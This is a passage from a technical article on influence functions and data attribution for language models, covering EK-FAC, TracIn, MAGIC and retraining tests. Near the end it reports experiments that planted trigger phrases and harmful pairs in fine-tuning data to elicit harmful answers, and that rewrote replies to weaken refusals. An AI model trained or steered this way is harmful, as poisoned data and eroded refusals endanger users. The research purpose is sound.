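The correction matters especially for language models. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, applies the same weights to every token (a word or part of a word), so the gradient for a passage is a sum of outer products, one per token. The curvature for a 512-token passage would be 512 times that of a single token if the tokens contributed independently, and 512² times if they all contributed identically. Grosse and colleagues expect directions related to grammar to be closer to the independent case and directions related to the passage's topic to be closer to the identical one, so no single multiplier would be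 right for every direction. They compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, then use the gradient of the whole passage in step 3.

The storage savings are very large. This table shows how many numbers must be stored for two layers with 4,096 inputs each, one with 4,096 outputs and the other with 16,384.

| | 4,096 outputs | 16,384 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (MP) | 16.8 million | 67.1 million |
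| Exact curvature matrix (M²P²) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| K-FAC (M² + P²) | 33.6 million | 285 million |
| EK-FAC (M² + P² + MP) | 50.3 million | 352 million |

At four bytes per number, the exact matrix for the square layer would take up about 1.1 petabytes, while EK-FAC needs about 200 megabytes. That is still three times the size of the layer itself, and for the wider layer EK-FAC needs more than five times the layer's size, so memory limits how large a model developers can handle.

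Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC's scores match the PBRF, which is the trained model's response to a small change in one example's weight. They used 500 training examples for each query. In small networks and in a language model with 810 million parameters, EK-FAC's scores correlated with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA's did, and both methods did better than ignoring the curvature. EK-FAC was also far faster over several queries, even counting the time to fit it, so it seems to be a good replacement for the older solvers.

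### The shortcuts of Grosse and colleagues

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the inversion, but not enough for a model with 52 billion parameters, and it doesn't reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues took several shortcuts to address both problems.

Like K-FAC, EK-FAC treats the layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of G that relates weights in different layers. Raising weights in one layer and lowering weights in the next may leave the network's output unchanged. The exact matrix gives such a change no penalty, but the approximation penalizes it. The benefit is that the score becomes a sum of contributions from each layer, which shows where in the network the influence arises. For the 52-billion-parameter model, splitting A and S into two blocks each halved the storage for those matrices. In tests on the 810-million-parameter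 model, the split lowered the correlation with full EK-FAC only slightly.

They also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and held everything else fixed. The MLP layers contain most of a transformer's parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. But training also changes the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, so a passage that affected the model mainly through attention could get a low score even if its effect was large.

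In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse et al. sometimes filtered the corpus by word overlap to reduce the number of training gradients they had to compute. For each query, they kept the 10,000 passages that scored highest on a variant of BM25 that adds up a rarity weight for every token a passage shares with the query. They warn that this biases the results. A passage that expresses the same idea in other words never reaches the influence calculation, so the filter can hide the abstract connections that make the larger models interesting. Two queries might also get different lists merely because the filter admitted different candidates.

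Their alternative was to scan unfiltered passages and share the work between queries. A training example's gradient is the same for every query, so a developer can compute it once, take its dot product with the vectors v of many queries, and then discard it. Saving the gradients to disk would not help, because reading them back takes longer than recomputing them. Keeping many vectors v in memory is difficult because each is as large as the part of the model under study.

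The gradient of a 30-token query is a sum of 30 outer products, so its rank is at most 30 and it can be stored in little space. The division in step 4 of EK-FAC removes this low-rank structure, but Grosse and colleagues found that a rank-32 approximation of v still caused negligible error in the scores. For the square layer, this approximation takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, a 64-fold saving, so hundreds of queries can share a single scan.

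The researchers estimated how many passages a scan must cover to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten, by fitting a curve to the highest scores from five million random passages. For most queries the answer was about five million. They scanned at least ten million, or about five billion tokens, but this was still a fraction of the corpus, and they say they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they show.

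### Scores for individual tokens

A passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so its influence score also splits into one score per token. Grosse and colleagues used these token scores to colour the influential words in a passage, which could help a user find the relevant phrase without reading all 512 tokens.

The colours are easy to misread. The highlighted token is the one just before the token being predicted, so if a passage trains the model to write "George" after "President", the colour falls on "President". Each token's contribution also depends on the text around it, because the layer's input reflects the earlier tokens and the gradient reflects the later ones. Deleting the token with the highest score might therefore change the model less than deleting another. Grosse and colleagues also could not learn much from whether a particular token's score was positive or negative.

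Grosse and colleagues also used the token scores to decide which passages to show. Passages whose influence came from very few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query, so they excluded a passage as spurious if the square root of the sum of its squared token scores was more than two-thirds of the sum of their absolute values. If the influence is spread equally over k tokens, this ratio is 1/√k, or 0.71 for two tokens and 0.58 for three. The rule therefore removes passages in which one or two tokens account for nearly all of the influence. They leave open whether the high scores of such passages are errors of the algorithm or real influence. If the influence is real, removing the passages makes the list a less accurate record of what influenced the model, even though it looks more sensible.

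The replies under study often came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the scores were computed on smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores can therefore show which passages made a pretrained model more likely to produce such a reply, but not why the assistant gave it.

### Gradient similarity and compressed gradients

The simplest alternative ignores the curvature and takes the dot product of the query's gradient with each training gradient. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

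TracIn(z, q) = Σ_k η_k ∇L(q, θ_k)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ_k)

Here θ_k and η_k are the parameters and step size at checkpoint k. The score uses the dot product because a training step of size η on example z lowers the query's loss by about η times that product. TracIn can thus detect an example that taught the model something early, even if its gradient is tiny by the end of training. It does not account for how later steps amplify or undo the effect of earlier ones.

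Other methods keep a curvature correction but compress the gradients first. TRAK uses a random projection, which reduces each gradient to k random combinations of its entries, so the curvature matrix is only k × k. LoGra instead uses the fact that the gradient is an outer product of a and g, and shrinks each of them before multiplying. If it cuts each from 4,096 numbers to 32, the gradient shrinks from 16.8 million numbers to 1,024, and LoGra never has to compute the full gradient.

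TrackStar compresses gradients and rescales them. It divides each gradient entry by its typical size during training, which the training software has usually already recorded. It corrects for curvature using the average products of compressed gradients from both the training data and the queries, and scales every gradient to length 1.

If the gradients can be compressed enough to store, a developer can compute them once and search them for each new query. Grosse and colleagues doubted that compression would work well for influence functions, because multiplying by the inverse curvature makes most directions about equally important, so no small set of directions contains most of the information.

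A rough calculation suggests that compressing gradients can distort the ranking of training examples, but that keeping more numbers reduces the problem. Randomly projecting two gradients to k numbers each adds a typical error of about 1/√k to the cosine of the angle between them, or 0.03 for k = 1,024. Among five million unrelated examples, the largest error would be about 0.16, enough to rank an irrelevant example above one with a true similarity of 0.1. Keeping 1,024 numbers for each of 48 weight matrices of similar importance reduces the typical error to about 0.005 and the largest to about 0.02. Compression may therefore be adequate for finding strong influences but unreliable for ordering weak ones.

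### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the inverse curvature with sampling. The procedure starts from the trained parameters and takes many small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards where they started. At each draw, the model computes its loss on the query and on every candidate training example. With positive scores again meaning support, the score is the covariance of the two losses:

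I(z, q) = Cov(L(z, θ), L(q, θ))

The training example z supports the output if the parameter changes that make the model worse on z also tend to make it worse on the query.

For a simple model, this gives nearly the same answer as the usual formula. In the earlier example, where the model predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose θ varies around 4 in a bell curve with variance σ². For the query 5, the covariance is 6σ² + σ⁴/2 for the training number 10 and −σ² + σ⁴/2 for the training number 3. When σ² is small, these are nearly proportional to 6 and −1, the two numbers' influence scores. The σ⁴ term comes from the curvature of the individual losses, which the usual linear formula omits.

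The method needs no gradients for individual examples and works with any kind of layer, including attention. It also gives scores between every pair of tokens with little extra computation. However, the loss on each candidate must be recalculated at every draw, so 1,000 draws require running the model 1,000 times per candidate. EK-FAC needs only one gradient per candidate, which many queries can share. *Bayesian Influence Functions* therefore recommends the method for small numbers of queries or for token-level scores. It also acknowledges that sampling properly around a neural network's parameters is notoriously difficult, and that researchers lack a rigorous way to choose the strength of the pull and the amount of noise. Both choices affect what the score measures, because they are part of its definition.

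### Following the training run

Except for TracIn, the methods above use only the finished model. SOURCE and MAGIC also use the training run, so they come closer to explaining where a behaviour came from.

SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each. It then works backwards from the end, estimating how much of an example's effect in one segment remains after the later ones. It requires a curvature approximation for each segment, which multiplies the work of fitting EK-FAC by the number of segments.

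MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example by working back through every training step. The training must consist of smooth operations, and the developer must be able to repeat it exactly, including its random choices. The method also needs the model's state at each step. Storing every state would take too much space, so MAGIC saves some and recomputes the rest. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers two versions. In the first, the number of saved states grows with log N, where N is the number of training steps, and the computation grows with N log N. The second saves more states, a number that grows with √N, but its computation grows only with N.

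A single backward pass gives every training example's score for one query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients returns the same weighted sum of their scores. The paper's methods, MAGE and SPELL, run a limited number of these passes and estimate each query's scores as the best combination of the results. Finding that combination takes one extra forward pass through the training run for each backward pass. MAGE uses sums that reduce the total squared error, which favours queries with large scores, while SPELL gives every query equal importance.

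This approach should work well if the queries have similar patterns of influence. It is risky for explaining a single prediction, because an unusual query's list may consist largely of examples that mattered for other queries. The tests used an image network and a language model with 92 million parameters, so it is also unclear how well the approach works at larger scales.

For each method, the table lists what a developer has to store and what must be available from training, besides the training data.

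| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main storage | Needed from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignored | None, or one gradient per example | Final model |
| TracIn | Ignored | Saved checkpoints | Several checkpoints and their step sizes |
| TRAK, LoGra | Estimated from compressed gradients | A short vector per example | Final model |
| TrackStar | Estimated from compressed, rescaled gradients | A short vector per example | Final model, preferably with the optimiser's records |
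| EK-FAC | Two matrices per layer, plus corrected eigenvalues | Several times the size of the layers | Final model |
| Bayesian influence functions | Replaced by sampling | One loss per example per draw | Final model |
| SOURCE | One approximation per segment | Curvature matrices for several checkpoints | Several checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Exact, through every step | Saved training states | The whole run, exactly repeatable |

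Quirke and colleagues generally advise using the method closest to MAGIC that time and hardware allow. They particularly recommend this when the exact order of the influential examples matters, as it does when a user sees only the top few.

### Software and hardware

Researchers can now use existing libraries instead of implementing these methods themselves. Kronfluence is a package for the PyTorch framework that computes K-FAC and EK-FAC scores for linear and convolutional layers. Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI released with their 2026 paper, covers EK-FAC, TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. A third library, dattri, has the widest range of methods but targets smaller models.

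Quirke and colleagues tested how large a model each library could handle on one machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre graphics processor. With EK-FAC, Bergson and Kronfluence could each handle models with up to 14 billion parameters, and dattri up to 0.77 billion. Ignoring the curvature raised the limits to 72 billion for Bergson and 32 billion for Kronfluence. Neither Bergson nor Kronfluence can handle the expert layers in recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Many of the largest open models use this design.

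Computing time depends mostly on the number of training gradients. By a common rule of thumb, a gradient takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so scanning ten million 512-token passages with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. An A100 that sustains 150 trillion operations per second would need about 17 days, and eight of them about two days. A corpus of ten trillion tokens is roughly 2,000 times larger. Collecting gradients during training takes less extra computation, because training computes them anyway. Quirke and colleagues estimate that Bergson's tool for doing so adds 17% to the running time.

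Most studies therefore use less data, a smaller model or a simpler method. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of five million sentences for models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and left out the eigenvalue correction because, in their experience, it did not clearly improve the results. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC on four open models with one to seven billion parameters, but scored only the fine-tuning examples, which are far fewer than the pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on 130 million tokens with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

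If a developer scores a random 2% of the corpus, there is a 98% chance that the most influential example is left out. The user still sees a list of top-ranked examples and cannot tell from it that stronger ones went unscored. Sampling is less of a problem for finding out what kinds of text influence a model, because the sample will usually still contain many similar passages.

### Settings that change the list

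Bergson's *Influence Functions & Preconditioners* lists six substitutes for the exact curvature, with damping and scaling gradients to length 1 as further options. These choices can change which training examples rank highest. Suppose that, after the curvature correction, a query has the gradient (1, 0) and two training examples have the gradients (3, 4) and (1, 0). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3 and 1, so the first example ranks higher. Scaling the gradients to length 1 changes the scores to 0.6 and 1, which reverses the order. Scaling keeps a few examples with huge gradients from appearing on every query's list of top examples, but the score no longer estimates how much the query's loss would change.

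The choice of loss also affects the scores. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the usual loss, cross-entropy, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gave a token. The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is 1 − p times as large. If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the key token a probability of 0.99, that token's cross-entropy gradient is 0.01 times its log-odds gradient, compared with 0.5 times for a token with a probability of 0.5. With cross-entropy, the sentence that states the fact may therefore contribute less to a document's score than the unpredictable words around it. Yu and colleagues get better results in tests where the sources are known by using log-odds and averaging only a document's highest token scores.

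A developer also has to choose the query, which can be one answer, part of an answer, or the average of many. Luo and colleagues averaged over 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, which suits the study of a general tendency but does not explain any single reply. If no fixed text captures the behaviour, Bergson can generate several replies, have another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour, and use the grades to weight the gradients. The resulting list also depends on the grader.

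All of these methods require the model's weights and the training examples. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website has neither, so only the company that trained it can produce the list. Quirke and colleagues note that even Llama and Qwen, two widely used families of open-weight models, come with only the final checkpoint, so researchers can apply SOURCE and MAGIC only to fine-tuning they carry out themselves. EK-FAC can work from the final checkpoint, but it can rank only the training examples the researchers have.

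## Retraining experiments: do the named examples change the prediction?

A developer can test a list of influential training examples by removing them and training the model again. If the list is faithful, the prediction should change more than it would after removing the same number of random examples. Researchers have run such experiments since 2017. The results range from near-perfect agreement to none, depending mostly on the model, the length of the training run and whether the random choices in training stay the same.

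### Two ways to test a ranking

The direct test is to remove the top-ranked training examples for one query, retrain, and measure how much the query's loss rises. This tests the list a user would see. But each query has its own top-ranked examples, so each needs its own retrained models, and the experiment doesn't test the rest of the ranking.

The alternative is to retrain the model many times, each time leaving out a random part of the training data. For each retrained model, researchers add up the influence scores of the missing examples to predict the change in the query's loss. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes across the retrained models. Researchers usually average it over many queries, as Chen and colleagues do, using the same retrained models for every query.

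Suppose a model has six training examples, A to F, and the influence scores predict that removing each one alone would change the loss on a query by 0.05, 0.03, 0.01, 0, −0.02 and −0.04. A researcher retrains the model five times, leaving out two examples each time.

| Examples left out | Predicted change | Actual change | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 6 | 4.0 | 1 | 2 |
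| B and D | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| A and F | 1 | −0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| C and E | −1 | 0.2 | 4 | 3 |
| D and F | −4 | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |

Four of the ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the LDS is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and chance gives about 0. Because only the order counts, the LDS is high even though the scores predicted the wrong direction of change for two of the five models.

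Random choices in training limit the LDS. If they cause half of the variation in loss between the retrained models, even perfect scores reach a correlation of only about 0.71, the square root of one half. If they cause 90% of it, the limit is 0.32, so an LDS of 0.3 may be nearly perfect there even though it would be poor in an experiment with a higher limit. Researchers can raise the limit by training several models on each subset and averaging their results, or remove it by fixing every random choice.

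The LDS is also weak evidence about the few examples at the top of the list. If each retrained model leaves out a random 1% of the data, only about 4% of the models will be missing at least one of a query's top four examples.

### The older record

In the earliest experiments, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to recognise handwritten digits and found that the changes in loss predicted by influence functions closely matched those from leave-one-out retraining. The predictions were accurate even when LiSSA, their iterative solver, drew fewer examples than the 55,000 in the training set. A much shorter run gave noisier scores but still found the most influential images. However, this was a favourable test, because logistic regression satisfies the assumptions behind the influence formula.

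*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) extended the comparison to several image networks. The scores were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, they were highly imprecise. Their accuracy also depended on the network's design, the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps the parameters small), how the inverse curvature was approximated, and which test images were chosen.

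Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments and the procedures for validating influence scores. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) report in *Better Hessians Matter* that the 2023 paper attributed part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluation. This fits Bae and colleagues' finding that leave-one-out retraining partly measures the effect of extra training.

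A more basic difficulty is that leave-one-out effects may differ from one training run to another. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small image networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images. They separately varied the random starting parameters, the order of the data and the batch size (the number of examples in each training step). For each of 200 test images, they compared the scores of all the training images between pairs of models. They used the exact inverse of the damped Hessian, so a crude curvature approximation cannot explain the results.

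| Method | Rank correlation: new starting parameters | New data order | New batch size | Shared top tenth: new starting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 59% |

The networks were 95% to 100% accurate, so they gave the same answers for nearly all of the images, but the training images that supported those answers were almost completely different. The rankings still overlapped more than chance, since two unrelated rankings would share only 10% of their top tenth. But if leave-one-out effects correlate at 0.04 between two runs, even a method that perfectly predicted the effects in one run would correlate at only about 0.04 with the results of retraining under another seed. Comparisons across seeds could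 explain much of the poor record of influence functions in networks.

TracIn and the gradient dot product score much better in the table, but a method can be stable without being accurate. A word search, for example, always returns the same examples. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments with deliberately corrupted training data, the most stable methods were the worst at finding the corrupted examples. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over several trained models. This made every method more stable, but the average doesn't describe the specific model that made the prediction.

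### Better curvature

The approximations used for large models could add further errors. More accurate curvature might not help, though, because networks already violate the formula's assumptions. Hong and colleagues tested whether it does on networks small enough to compare with the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 eight-by-eight-pixel images of digits. They introduced the usual simplifications in stages, starting with the Gauss–Newton matrix, then separating the layers, then using K-FAC's two small matrices per layer. They also varied the length of training and the depth and width of the networks.

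More accurate curvature estimates consistently gave better scores. Most of the drop in scores came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. That is a good reason to prefer EK-FAC to K-FAC, at least in small networks.

The case is less settled for language models. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction when they used compressed gradients, and they suggest that ignoring curvature altogether may be a better choice than it seems. Hong's experiments do not rule this out, since networks with 64 inputs may behave quite differently from a language model with compressed gradients.

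### Exact derivatives and fixed seeds

The largest improvement came from changing both the method and the test. MAGIC differentiates the query's loss through the whole training run, and its retraining test keeps every random choice fixed. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of ResNet-9, an image network, and measured an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions and replies, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which a high LDS does not require.

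The difference between an LDS of 0.25 and one of 0.96 matters a great deal at the top of a list. Chen and colleagues derive that the LDS is roughly the correlation, over all training examples, between the estimated and the true scores. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves over 50,000 examples, the size of ResNet-9's training set. With a correlation of 0.96, the method's top-ranked example would typically be first or second by its true score. With 0.5 it would be around 900th, and with 0.25 around 7,000th. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because real scores often include a few extreme values, which are easier to find. Even so, a method with a modest LDS may be a poor way to pick the top four examples, even if it is useful for choosing thousands.

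MAGIC's results apply only to smooth training procedures, meaning those in which a slightly larger change in an example's weight has a proportionately larger effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that for these, no method that adds up separate scores for each example can predict the effect of removing examples well. Developers can often use a smooth version instead, but they have to do so before training the model they want to explain.

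### How far back the scores reach

Two papers from 2026 test how accurate such methods remain when training is longer or more aggressive. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run unchanged, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. If training uses each example only once, the actual change is the leave-one-out effect under a fixed seed.

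Deng and colleagues found that many earlier methods assume the wrong optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. These methods assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most developers now use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. The team derived scores for AdamW and compared them with the SGD scores on models trained with AdamW. The table gives the rank correlations of both sets of scores with retraining at the highest and lowest learning rates, which set the size of the training steps.

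| Model and training data | Learning rate | Scores that assume SGD | Scores that assume AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, digits | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
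| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser helped everywhere, but the learning rate often mattered as much. The scores rely on a linear approximation of each training step's effect, which is less accurate for larger steps, and the errors accumulate until training ends. Scores are therefore more accurate for examples used late in training than for those used early. Deng and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the error in each example's score without retraining. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so a developer could use them to flag the least reliable scores.

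Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, extended MAGIC much further back, to the beginning of a language model's training. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic included chains in which a multiplication came before an addition. They tested the models on 200 problems with the operations in the opposite order.

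MAGIC failed over the smaller model's full run of 30,518 steps. As the method worked backwards through the run, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.5%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the full run, far more than the usual 32-bit format can hold, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Clipping the derivative to a maximum size made the scores finite but not accurate. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, and with only 12 retrained models each, neither differs reliably from zero.

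Short stretches of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model from before, during and after it learned the skill, trained each for 100 more steps, and scored only the data used in those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for all four checkpoints and at least 0.99 for three. A plain gradient dot product had an LDS near zero on the same retrained models. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so the longer stretch may not be the only cause.

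MAGIC can therefore explain a short fine-tuning run very well, but it can't yet trace an ability back through pretraining. This is a serious limit, because most questions about where a model's knowledge came from are about pretraining.

Lee and colleagues also help explain the instability that Karthikeyan and Søgaard found. When they trained on the same blocks of text with a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Estimation error is not a good explanation, because retraining had confirmed the scores within a run, so the blocks seem to have had different effects in different runs.

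The kinds of data at the extremes were more consistent. Arithmetic with its steps written out, and isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", were two to three times as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall. After eight passes through the data without the step-by-step examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when data was removed at random. Those examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have learned the format from them as well as the arithmetic.

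### Do influence functions work on large language models?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they mostly do not. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared three kinds of influence score (LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and a plain gradient dot product) with representation similarity, a nearest-neighbour search on the model's internal representations.

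Each of the three tasks tested whether a method's top-ranked example was of the expected kind. In the first, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful request-and-answer pairs with harmless ones, and the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was supposed to be a harmful pair. In the second, it was supposed to belong to the query's class, such as the same emotion or the same type of arithmetic problem. In the third, certain phrases in a request triggered harmful answers, and the top-ranked example was supposed to contain the same phrase. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked example was as expected. The ranges cover the three influence scores.

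| Task | Llama 2: influence | Llama 2: similarity | Mistral: influence | Mistral: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs, 50% of the data | 93–95% | 98% | 83–93% | 100% |
| Harmful pairs, 8% of the data | 0–7% | 98% | 10–21% | 96% |
| Emotion, five classes | 27–33% | 89% | 36–44% | 92% |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14–39% | 100% | 32–54% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98–99% | 100% | 94–96% | 100% |
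| One trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% | 79–82% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26–43% | 100% | 16–20% | 96% |

When harmful pairs made up 8% of the data, a random choice would have found one 8% of the time. On Llama 2, two of the three scores found one less than 1% of the time. For one question about insider trading, both ranked a harmless explanation of linear regression first. Results so far below chance suggest that a few harmless examples with large gradients topped almost every list. Scaling the gradients to equal length might have reduced this problem.

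Most of this evidence depends on an assumption about which examples ought to be influential. The assumption is reasonable for the harmful pairs, because Llama 2 gave harmful answers to about 90% of test requests after training on the mixture and to fewer than 1% after training on harmless data alone. It is less secure for the classes, because a sad sentence may well help a model recognise a happy one. Counting matches within a class also favours methods based on similarity.

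In one retraining check, Li and colleagues pooled the examples that each method ranked highest and fine-tuned new models on them. For emotion and grammar, the examples chosen by similarity produced better models. For arithmetic, every method's examples worked about as well as the full dataset. This shows which examples are good to train on, but not which ones caused a given answer.

They propose three causes for the failure, one of which is that the curvature correction does almost nothing. If the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, they argue, its damped inverse is close to 1/λ times the identity matrix, which leaves the ranking unchanged. LiSSA's results were indeed nearly the same as the plain dot product's. But the argument holds only where the curvature is small compared with the damping. With λ = 0.1, the damped inverse in a direction of curvature 10 is about 0.1, whereas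 1/λ is 10, and training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions.

They also blame uncertain convergence, since the accuracy of the influence scores fluctuated during fine-tuning while the accuracy of similarity did not. They consider the most fundamental cause to be that influence functions measure changes in parameters, not in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, yet only the harmful data changed its behaviour much. This objection seems weaker than the others, because an influence score multiplies the parameters' movement by the query's gradient. The score therefore depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length, so two movements of equal length can have very different scores.

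Later results give more support to the conclusion that these particular methods fail than to the claim that the idea itself does. In MAGIC's test on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, earlier approximations were also useless, but the exact derivative predicted the effects of removing training examples almost perfectly. Deng's results suggest that part of the trouble comes from the wrong optimiser and large training steps. Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, so their numbers don't directly apply to it.

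### Deleting, doubling and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested EK-FAC on four open-weight models: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they scored 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their effect on 300 suitable refusals. They took the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the most positive scores, which should strengthen abstention, and the 1,600 with the most negative, which should weaken it.

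One example from the supporting group was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, answered with a refusal because she is fictional. One from the opposing group was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", answered confidently.

Luo and colleagues retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order, after one of three changes:

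- They deleted the chosen examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in training.
- They kept the questions but rewrote the replies, either to decline or to comply. The new replies came from lists of stock sentences, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

As a control, they made the same changes to random examples.

Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak and inconsistent effects. These changes did not reliably work better than the same changes to random examples, and some moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights, or halving or doubling the number of chosen examples, did not produce the expected pattern either. This is disappointing for influence functions, because their formula describes the effect of changing an example's weight.

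Rewriting the replies in the same examples so that they decline to answer worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after training on the rewritten replies.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Supporting examples rewritten | Opposing examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
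| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

Rewriting replies so that they complied reduced abstention, and rewriting more replies generally had a larger effect in both directions. The models did not start refusing everything, and the gains were largest for the kinds of question used in the scoring, but the models also declined more questions that they should have answered. In OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC found better examples to rewrite than TRAK, gradient similarity or gradient size did. Ignoring the sign of the influence scores made little difference, so the scores seem to have been better at finding relevant examples than at predicting the direction of each example's effect.

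The pattern was similar but less consistent when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B's refusals of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of such requests, the original model had a safety score of 84%. Doubling the weight of the supporting examples lowered it to 82%, and doubling the weight of the opposing examples raised it to 86%, both the opposite of the expected effect. Rewriting the supporting examples to comply cut the score to 42%, while rewriting random examples cut it to 63%. On a set of "do anything now" prompts, however, rewriting random examples reduced safety slightly more than rewriting the chosen ones.

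Rewriting an example has a larger effect than deleting it, and this follows from the formula. Suppose an example's original reply has an influence score of 1 for some refusal, and a rewritten reply to the same question would score 9. Deleting the example removes 1, while rewriting it removes 1 and adds 9, a net change of 8. The larger effect comes mostly from a reply that was not in the original training data, so it is not evidence that the old reply caused the model's behaviour.

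An example can therefore be worth editing even if it didn't cause the output. Editing the reply to a question about Alice's social security number can be a good way to teach a model to decline or answer similar questions later. This is useful to someone who wants to change the model, whatever the original reply contributed. But explaining why the model declined requires knowing what the original reply did, and deletion is the more relevant test for that.

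The deleted examples may still have affected the original prediction, since the retrained model may have learned the same pattern from the other 62,400 examples, much as three near-identical spam messages make up for the loss of a fourth. But a user who sees an influential example as an explanation will probably assume that it made a difference, and in these experiments deleting even 1,600 such examples did not reliably change the prediction.

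Luo and colleagues also found that OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 42% of their supporting examples and 50% of their opposing ones, when chance would give 2.5%. Rankings from OLMo2-1B were also useful for choosing which replies to rewrite for the other three models. The models agreed far more than the runs Lee and colleagues compared, perhaps because averaging over 300 queries ranks examples on the right topic above those that happened to matter in one run.

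### What retraining cannot settle

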